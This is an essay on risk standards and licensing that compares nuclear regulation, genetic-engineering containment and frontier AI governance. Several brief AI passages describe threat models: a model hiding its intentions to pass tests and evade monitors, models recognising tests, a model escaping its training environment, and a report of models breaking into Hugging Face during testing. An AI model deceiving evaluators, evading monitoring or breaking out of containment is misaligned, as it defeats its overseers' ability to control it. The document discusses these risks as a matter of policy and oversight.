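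Nobody can observe a yearly risk of five in ten million, so engineers also use a benchmark for core damage, an earlier step in an accident in which the fuel overheats and starts to fail. The benchmark is no more than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the United States, with about 94 reactors, would average one event every 106 years or so, and the world, with about 440, would average one every 23 years or so. A risk that seems negligible at a single plant would therefore mean a meltdown somewhere in the world about once a generation, and twice as often if the number of reactors doubled.

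The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in which the benchmark predicts two events. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima are the three well-known accidents. If the true rate equalled the benchmark, three or more accidents would still happen by chance about 32% of the time. Counting the five damaged reactors separately makes the record look worse, since five or more independent events would have only a 5% chance, but the three at Fukushima had a common cause. Some early and experimental plants also suffered partial melting, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. On the other hand, the reactor at Chernobyl was of a type that no American regulator had licensed. The accident record suggests that the benchmark is about right for the reactors people have actually run, perhaps somewhat optimistic, but the record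 can't support a more precise estimate.

Risk calculations for individual plants deserve less trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Engineers first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had worked much less reliably than the calculations assumed. A numerical standard therefore depends on a reliable method for showing that a plant meets it, and an operator who chooses optimistic inputs will seem safer than one who does not.

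The goals also cover only some of the harm an accident can cause. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed nobody in the short term. A plant could meet both goals and still have an accident like that one.

### Containment levels for genetic engineering

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, had less evidence to work from when it wrote rules for genetic engineering. There were no accident statistics, and nobody could draw an accident tree for a microbe that did not exist yet. The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, the year after the Asilomar meeting, ranked experiments by estimated hazard and required stricter containment for those ranked more hazardous.

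Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on weakened strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In an EK2 strain, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. An EK3 strain also had to pass tests in animals. Researchers could trade one kind of containment for the other. Most work with primate DNA needed either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain, while DNA from other mammals needed only P3 with EK2. The stricter rule for primate DNA was based on a guess that it was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. The NIH banned a few experiments, such as giving bacteria the gene for a very potent toxin.

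Evidence then began to replace the guesses. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic when scientists added genes to it. Government scientists also tried to produce the feared result in a P4 laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and several times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

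The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research are probably the best example of a standard that began strict and became looser for good reasons. Containment allowed the research to continue, and the research produced the evidence for relaxing the rules. The historian Susan Wright has argued that pressure from scientists and the new biotechnology industry also had much to do with the loosening. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so companies followed them voluntarily.

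K-12 was convenient to study because it remained the same organism throughout. Frontier AI developers build more capable systems every few months, so evidence that one model is safe may be only weak evidence that the next one is.

### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers have adopted a version of the same idea in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the basic form, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the work if the protections are not ready. In its main example, the capability is guiding a novice through the construction of a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is that ordinary customers have no easy way to get that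 help. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming soon can still agree on what should happen if it does. Committing in advance also makes it harder for a sincere optimist to explain away a bad test result.

In August 2026, one of these thresholds led OpenAI to restrict work on its Astra models. The company judged that the models might have a Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework, so it required its strictest security for all work on them. Many tasks stayed paused until they could move to better-protected systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while the evidence was still preliminary. Acting on preliminary evidence is sensible when the proof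 might be an attack. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, and a less careful company in the same position could have continued.

Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) examined mainly the first version of Anthropic's framework and found no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds. Kasirzadeh also called for a way to hold developers accountable when they wrongly place a dangerous model below a threshold. Some frameworks let a company weaken its standards in response to its rivals, which makes the thresholds even less dependable.

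A threshold that applied to every developer would reduce the advantage of being careless. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such thresholds late in 2026. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each one. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the scores OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced.

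### Safety cases and the missing failure rate

Crossing a threshold means a developer should add protection, but it does not settle whether that protection is sufficient. To judge that, AI developers have borrowed the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer must make the argument, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. A safety case suits a new technology better than a checklist does, because a regulator who does not know every hazard cannot list every test.

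In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the method earlier, during training. Under the proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers would have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures, such as storing tamper-proof records of what AI agents did and blocking a run if a model recognises tests too often. The guidelines do not cover the use of the model after training.

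*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes a review procedure for training runs. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report on each safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

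When developers decide separately, one who sincerely underestimates the danger can cause harm. If any one of three reviewers can stop a run, a dangerous run goes ahead only when all three are mistaken. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do is one in 1,000. The real figure must be higher, because colleagues who read the same document and share an interest in finishing the model will not make independent errors. For that reason, adding a reviewer from outside the company would help more than adding a fourth executive.

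By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. It also describes a form of defence in depth that relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour after release. As in a reactor, a single cause could defeat several layers. For example, a model skilled at hiding its intentions might both pass behavioural tests and evade the monitors.

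In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the September guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. David Robinson, who resigned after writing the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, was less hopeful about written procedures. He wanted AI companies to have the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports but blamed their culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

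None of these documents contains an agreed failure rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves others to decide what is unacceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve company policies, likewise describes their purpose as keeping risk at an "acceptable level". Researchers at Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. They said a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but did not say what that limit should be.

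An AI equivalent of the core damage benchmark would need an event to count, a unit of exposure and an acceptable rate. Suppose the event is a model escaping from its training environment and attacking an outside system, and the unit is one frontier training run. If five companies each carry out ten such runs a year, and the public will accept one escape in a century, then each run may have at most a one-in-5,000 chance of an escape. By the rule of three, showing directly that the rate is that low would take 15,000 runs without an escape, or 300 years at the assumed pace. A developer would instead have to estimate the rate from the failure rates of separate safeguards, as reactor engineers do, and expect the estimate to be wrong by a large factor.

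Even a rough limit on acceptable risk would help. Without one, a company that tolerates a 1% chance of disaster and a company that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance can both claim to have made a safety case. A regulator then has no basis for rejecting the first company's limit, and the second company falls behind because its stricter limit takes longer to meet.

### Rules that make products less safe

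A standard can do harm if it applies to only some of the companies that make a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, considers a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Laufer's example of a specialist's product, given in Fast Company Middle East, is an application that writes clinical notes. Each firm can pay to make the product safer, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

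In the paper's worked example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, the point at which the cost of a little more safety equals its share of the extra revenue. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now add nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist supply the whole 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, half of the revenue, at no cost. The specialist receives the same 0.245 but spends 0.49² = 0.2401, so it keeps about 0.005. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer gains at the specialist's expense.

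Safety can fall further. With an equal split, the developer prefers to add nothing whenever half the required level exceeds the 0.1875 profit it made without a rule, so any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. At 0.38, the product is about a quarter less safe than it would be with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak requirement always lowers safety as long as both firms receive part of the revenue, but a requirement at or above the unregulated level cannot lower it.

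If both firms face a minimum, with the developer required to bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1, the product is twice as safe as before and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. A promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it promised. The rule makes the promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

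The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that firms always comply, and its authors did not test it on real companies. It also assumes that safer products earn more, which may not hold in a race where customers pay mainly for capability. Still, the mechanism requires only that a developer knows someone else will have to fix its product. That is a realistic concern in the United States. State laws there have mostly covered downstream uses such as hiring, as PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* notes, while federal attention has gone to frontier developers. A state that regulates only hiring software should at least ask for more than the software's vendors already provide.

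### Whether nuclear standards became too strict

The opposite complaint about nuclear power is that regulators have caused deaths by demanding too much safety. Nuclear plants compete with coal plants, whose smoke kills people every day in normal operation. In a 2007 study for *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, and nuclear power less than 0.1. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year, so using coal in its place would kill around 200 people annually. If a reactor damaged its core once in 10,000 years, and every such event killed 10,000 people, the average would be one death a year, or ten with a benchmark ten times looser.

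The engineer Jack Devanney, who founded a reactor design company, made a related argument in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). Operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and there is no level at which they can stop reducing them. If nuclear power becomes cheaper, operators can afford further reductions, which then count as reasonable, so the savings go into more protection instead of cheaper electricity. Similar complaints prompted recent changes to reactor licensing in the United States.

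Defenders of the standards reply that the low death rate is partly a result of those standards, so it might not stay low under looser ones. They also point out that regulation was only one of the industry's problems. American utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The number of lives a reactor saves also depends on what it replaces. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated about three deaths per terawatt-hour for gas, and a reactor that replaces wind or solar power saves few lives or none.

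Accidents can also lead countries to burn more coal and gas. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and imported more fossil fuel. Germany closed eight reactors within months and the rest by 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German closures led to about 1,100 more deaths a year, mainly from air pollution. So a standard loose enough to allow a serious accident could increase deaths from air pollution, as could one that makes reactors too expensive to build.

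The charge is more convincing against particular rules that are expensive and remove very little risk than against the strictness of the whole system. A rule without a stopping point deserves suspicion in any field, because a regulator who never says how much safety is enough cannot tell when to stop adding requirements. Applying the same test to AI would require an estimate of the lives lost to delay, and nobody has one as solid as the figures for coal smoke.

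## Choosing what to license and what to control

A safety standard does little good if developers can ignore it. To prevent that, a government can make developers get permission first, punish them after something goes wrong, or control something they cannot work without. Nuclear regulators do all three. In genetic engineering, some work needs permission, but much does not. AI law so far mostly requires developers to report and publish information.

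### Permission beforehand or punishment afterwards

Companies can sell most products without prior approval. If a ladder breaks, the maker pays, so it has a reason to build strong ladders. Licensing delays good products along with bad ones and requires officials who understand the product, so governments usually reserve it for products such as medicines, airliners and reactors.

Licensing is most useful when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose a new organism has a 70% chance of being harmless, in which case releasing it is worth 100, and a 30% chance of doing permanent damage of 150. Releasing it at once is worth 70 − 45 = 25 on average. If a review costs 10 and shows whether the organism is harmful, the average rises to 70 − 10 = 60, because nobody releases a harmful one. But if the developer could recall the organism at the first sign of trouble and limit the damage to 20, immediate release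 would be worth 70 − 6 = 64, more than the 60 expected with a review.

No review of these technologies is that accurate. But when the damage is permanent, a review that caught only half of the harmful organisms would be worth 70 − 22.5 − 10 = 37.5, which is still more than the value of immediate release.

A licence also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. A regulator who can only punish must show that a product did harm, whereas a developer who needs a licence must show that it is safe enough. The side with the burden of proof will usually lose when little can be proved either way.

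### What makes a good control point

A regulator that cannot watch every developer may be able to watch something they all need. This control point should be indispensable, so that developers cannot work around it, and scarce enough that there are few suppliers to supervise. It should also be countable and hard to hide, so that the regulator can tell when some of it is missing.

| Control point | Indispensable | Scarce | Countable | Hard to hide |
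|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, for most reactors; a bomb can use plutonium instead | Yes | Yes, by weight | Enrichment plants more than the material |
| Mail-order DNA | For many users | No | Orders are, though buyers can disguise them | No |
| AI chips | Yes, for frontier training | Yes | Yes | In large numbers |
| Model weights | Yes, to run the model | Not once someone copies them | No | No |

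A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Vermeer argues that controls on nonphysical things, such as secrecy rules, are often necessary but rarely sufficient, and that effective systems have mainly controlled physical assets. His evidence from nuclear weapons is encouraging. President John F. Kennedy predicted that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could. Control of materials explains only part of this, because treaties and alliances also held the number down.

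Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Enrichment, the process that raises this share, requires a specialised plant that few countries have. In the United States, possessing significant amounts of enriched uranium requires a licence. Abroad, IAEA inspections and agreements among nuclear suppliers serve a similar purpose.

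### From application to operation

An American power company that wants to build a reactor applies to the NRC with an analysis of the plant's safety and environmental effects. NRC staff check that the application is complete, then spend months or years questioning the company about the design and the site. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the safety analysis. People who live nearby can challenge the application before a board of judges.

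If the NRC grants a combined licence, the company may build the plant but not yet start it. Inspectors watch the construction. The company may load fuel, begin a chain reaction and raise the power in steps only after the NRC finds that it has passed the tests listed in its licence. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build two reactors and got their licences in 2012. The NRC allowed fuel loading at the first reactor in 2022, and that reactor entered commercial service in July 2023. Construction delays took up much more of that time than the licensing review did.

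Under an older procedure, which is still available, a company gets one permit to build and applies later for another to operate. For example, the owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion on it but never ran it commercially, because local governments would not cooperate on an evacuation plan. A late refusal is expensive for the company, which puts pressure on the regulator to approve the plant. The combined licence settles most questions before the company spends the money.

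### The regulator that was also a promoter

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a conflict of interest. According to a short history by the NRC, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the AEC three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, encouraging private nuclear power, and protecting the public from radiation. If the AEC required expensive safety equipment, it slowed the industry Congress had told it to encourage.

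There is good evidence that this affected the AEC's judgement. In 1957 it published an estimate that a very severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, when companies were planning much larger reactors, put the figure as high as 45,000. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973, when it faced a lawsuit. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's way of reviewing environmental damage made a mockery of the law. Critics also attacked the agency's rules on radiation limits, reactor safety and the choice of sites.

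By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should regulate and promote it. The Energy Reorganization Act gave regulation to the NRC from January 1975 and promotion to a new research agency. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle's (2025) official history of the split. An NRC (2014) article credits the separation with making American oversight credible, though the NRC is not a neutral judge of its own founding. The Three Mile Island accident, four years after the split, shows at least that separation did not guarantee good regulation.

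### Competition reaches the NRC

A race can put pressure on regulators as well as developers. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that blamed the NRC for holding back nuclear power. Its reasons for reform included dependence on geopolitical rivals and the electricity needs of AI. It noted that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

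Under the order, the NRC must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months, cut its staff overall, and reduce its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum. It must reconsider the rule that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and consider fixed limits instead. It must also weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had already told the NRC, in a 2024 law, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

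The changes differ in how much they threaten safety. Fixed radiation limits would answer Devanney's complaint about a rule with no stopping point, and the NRC could still set them strictly. A deadline need not weaken a review, because the NRC can meet it by refusing a license. A deadline combined with staff losses is more worrying, because fewer people have to do the same work in less time. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the agency was losing its most experienced staff, and a White House budget proposal would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. The instruction to weigh benefits brings back part of the AEC's conflict, although an executive order cannot repeal the legal requirement of adequate protection.

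By November 2026 the NRC had carried out much of the order. It set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings but dropped a plan to make challengers argue the merits of their objections before a ruling on whether the objections could be heard (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). It also narrowed its advisory committee's role (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026).

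### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

A second order, the Federal Register's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), let some developers test their designs without NRC licensing. It directed the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting chain reactions in all three by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, and the companies paid all the costs.

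The legal basis is a distinction between research and commerce. The NRC licenses reactors built to show that a design is suitable for commercial use, and the order classified the pilot reactors as research because they would not sell electricity. But the Department of Energy describes the programme as a way to "fast-track commercial licensing", which makes the distinction look weak.

Five reactors in the department's two start-up programmes went critical, meaning that their chain reactions sustained themselves, by early August:

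| Reactor | Date in 2026 | Site | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | State energy laboratory, Utah | Pilot |
| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Oklo Groves-1 | 5 August | Private land, Texas | Pilot |

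The President's order asked for three reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's met that description by the deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had beaten the goal with four reactors, which is true if reactors at any site count. POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) calls Valar's reactor the first authorised by the department and built outside the laboratory system. Unity came through a separate programme (POWER, *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026) identifies Oklo's reactor as the first on private land, but it started a month after the deadline.

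Progress was still fast. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new small reactor designs that went critical by late November, including two at a federal test centre in Nevada, and three more that were close to it. Developers went through five stages of approval, ending with a full safety analysis and a readiness review. Valar received preliminary approval of its safety analysis in February and final approval in April, and its reactor went critical in June. The NRC took almost 42 months to review one earlier small-reactor design, though that design was for commercial use.

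Most of these first tests ran at almost no power. They confirmed the physics of the core but revealed little about cooling, controls or behaviour over months of operation. Seven reactor start-ups also reveal little about the risk of accidents. Even if all seven went perfectly, the calculation behind the rule of three would still allow for a serious failure in up to 35% of such start-ups. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, and the possible damage is also much smaller than at a power station. Valar's reactor has an initial test power of 100 kilowatts of heat, about one 30,000th of a large reactor's output.

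The department made the process faster partly by rewriting its own rules. National Public Radio (NPR) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders before they were public. OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that they loosened protection for groundwater, reduced record-keeping and abolished at least one key safety role. By NPR's count, the department cut about 750 pages, two-thirds of the original, according to Michigan Public (2026). How the department made the changes matters more than the number of pages, which is little guide to safety. In Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), NPR reported that the department consulted the companies but not the public, and exempted the reactors from environmental review. The department said that the requirements it cut were unnecessary and that safety had not suffered.

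Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that the programme was going back to the 1950s. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the department that inherited the AEC's promotional work now decides whether private reactors may start. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* offers the best defence of the programme, arguing that nuclear projects have often run into trouble because the first real test of a design was also the first commercial plant. Small prototypes let developers find mistakes while they are cheap to fix, which is a good reason for light rules on small test reactors at remote sites.

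It is a weaker reason to trust the same approval for a commercial plant near a town. Since 25 November 2026, companies applying for commercial licences have been able to rely on earlier approvals by the Department of Energy or the military. The NRC's rule requires them to show how the earlier work meets NRC requirements and to deal with anything that has changed. The NRC says it will still do an independent review, but the executive order directed it to consider only new risks, not those the other agencies had addressed. Unless NRC staff question the earlier safety analyses thoroughly, the pilot will have been a way around the regulator rather than a research programme.

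### Grants, trials and releases

Genetic engineering uses enzymes, bacteria and laboratory equipment that are cheap and widely available. It needs no scarce material like enriched uranium that governments could restrict, so they have mostly controlled funding and permission to use the results.

Grant conditions are simple to enforce while researchers depend on public money, since a university that breaks the NIH's containment rules can lose its funding, but privately funded work can escape them. In 2017 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans revealed that it had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail for about $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the work, which was legal. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but the same methods could help someone make smallpox. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials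 to plan limits on dangerous biological research that receives no federal funding.

Private companies also need permission to run clinical trials. In the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory results and trial plan, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. Since late 2015, Congress has used annual budget laws to prevent the agency from considering trials of heritable genome editing in embryos. Releasing a modified organism outdoors usually requires approval too. The Department of Agriculture handles most plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency handles many microbes. European Union law requires written consent before any deliberate release.

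These permissions work best on companies that want to sell something, because a drug or seed that skipped the approvals cannot be sold legally. They protect less against someone who does not need to sell anything. In 1985 a California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, injected frost-preventing bacteria into trees on its own roof without approval, and the authorities learned of it only the following year.

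### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are the closest equivalent in genetic engineering to uranium suppliers. A customer sends a DNA sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for anything suspicious. Many of the largest companies screen orders voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009.

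American rules have again worked through federal funding. A 2024 policy required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. It covered sequences of 200 letters or more, and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in late 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. As 2026 began, no federal law required every supplier to screen every customer. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year that would require it. The United Kingdom's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal is not binding unless the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

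This left out private buyers who use a supplier that does not screen, and people who own a benchtop machine that makes DNA. The gap also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their cheaper competitors skip. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

Screening can fail even when suppliers do it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with approval from the FBI, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. An update caught most of the redesigned sequences but missed about 3% of those most likely to work. Screening is still cheap enough to be worth requiring. It should raise the skill an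 attacker needs, but it does not block attackers as reliably as controlling uranium does.

### Counting compute

AI law has borrowed the idea of basing rules on a measurable quantity from nuclear regulation. Several governments use the number of calculations that go into training a model to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
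| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |

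New York has passed a law with the same threshold as California's. A regulator can estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (weights) by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

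That much compute is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, drawing roughly 45 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment. Very few companies can design or make such chips, so a government can count them as they leave the factory. The United States already restricts their export. Counting will become harder because newer chips do more work each and a developer can spread training across several sites.

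A finished model is hard to control because it is easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Meta published them for anyone to download. If someone later found a dangerous capability in the model, Meta could remove the file from its website but could not delete the copies people had already made. A regulator who wants to control weights therefore has to act before they are published or stolen.

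A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that rate holds, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is well below the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain. If the halving time were 14 months, the model would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, and if it were five months, about 3.6 × 10²³.

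The largest developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the threshold would include more of the small, capable models but also many harmless ones. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate a model below it, which is a sensible precaution. Compute is a good basis for choosing which developers to examine first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

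### Whether to license AI training

None of these thresholds makes a developer wait for permission, and as of late 2026 no major jurisdiction appears to license the training of frontier AI. A European developer has to notify the Commission and a Californian one has to publish documents, but both can keep training in the meantime. China comes closest to a licence, since companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many AI services to the public, but these rules apply to release rather than training.

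Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in May 2023, telling the US Senate that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body later that year. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

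Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, opposes requiring approval by default. He argues that people learn to make a technology safer by trying it, and that refusing approval does hidden harm through lost products, higher prices and slower growth. He says regulation stopped this learning in nuclear power. He also thinks countries will not hold back while their adversaries continue. He accepts stricter rules for particular uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

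The argument for learning by trial and error is strong where errors are small and reversible, so it supports the small test reactors. It is much weaker for publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Thierer's point about foreign competitors is harder to answer, because requiring licences in one country gives developers elsewhere an advantage unless they face similar rules.

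Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to meet its requirements, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead. Altman's support for licensing makes this concern understandable. A high compute threshold reduces the problem, since a company that can afford 32,000 chips can afford to apply for a license. But as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the regulator will have to choose between missing such models and licensing small firms. Rules on use cannot replace licensing where the danger comes from training itself, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

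AI safety cases do not yet have an agreed failure rate to meet, so a first licence could instead require secure storage of the weights, outside testing, monitoring during training, and a named person who can stop the run. An official can check each of these without proving that the model is safe. It would make sense to require approval before a very large training run, as the combined licence does before construction, because a developer that has already spent a billion dollars will press hard for permission to release. A regulator could then decide on release in a second, shorter review, with the strictest conditions for publishing weights.

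The choice of agency also matters. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the testing programme in the Department of Energy, which has laboratories, secure facilities and experience with dangerous technology. But in November 2025 President Trump also told the department to build a national AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission. If the department also regulated AI, it would have to judge the safety of a technology it had been ordered to advance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power from 1954 until Congress split it.

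## Agreements among developers to hold back

No major government yet requires developers to get a licence to train frontier AI, and writing such a law would take years. In the meantime, developers could agree among themselves to take more care. Such an agreement is weak because a company in a race can gain by breaking it. But biologists stopped part of their own research in 1974, and American nuclear operators have inspected one another since 1980. Both efforts worked better than a sceptic would have predicted. In 2026, AI companies began attempting something similar.

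### How long a secret breach can last

Suppose a company earns *C* a month while everyone keeps an agreement, and a larger amount, *D*, while it secretly breaks it. When the others find out, they abandon the agreement too, and the company's earnings fall to *P*, which is less than *C*. The race may end in any month, and *δ* is the chance that it continues into the next. If rivals need *k* months to notice a breach, keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating when

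*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

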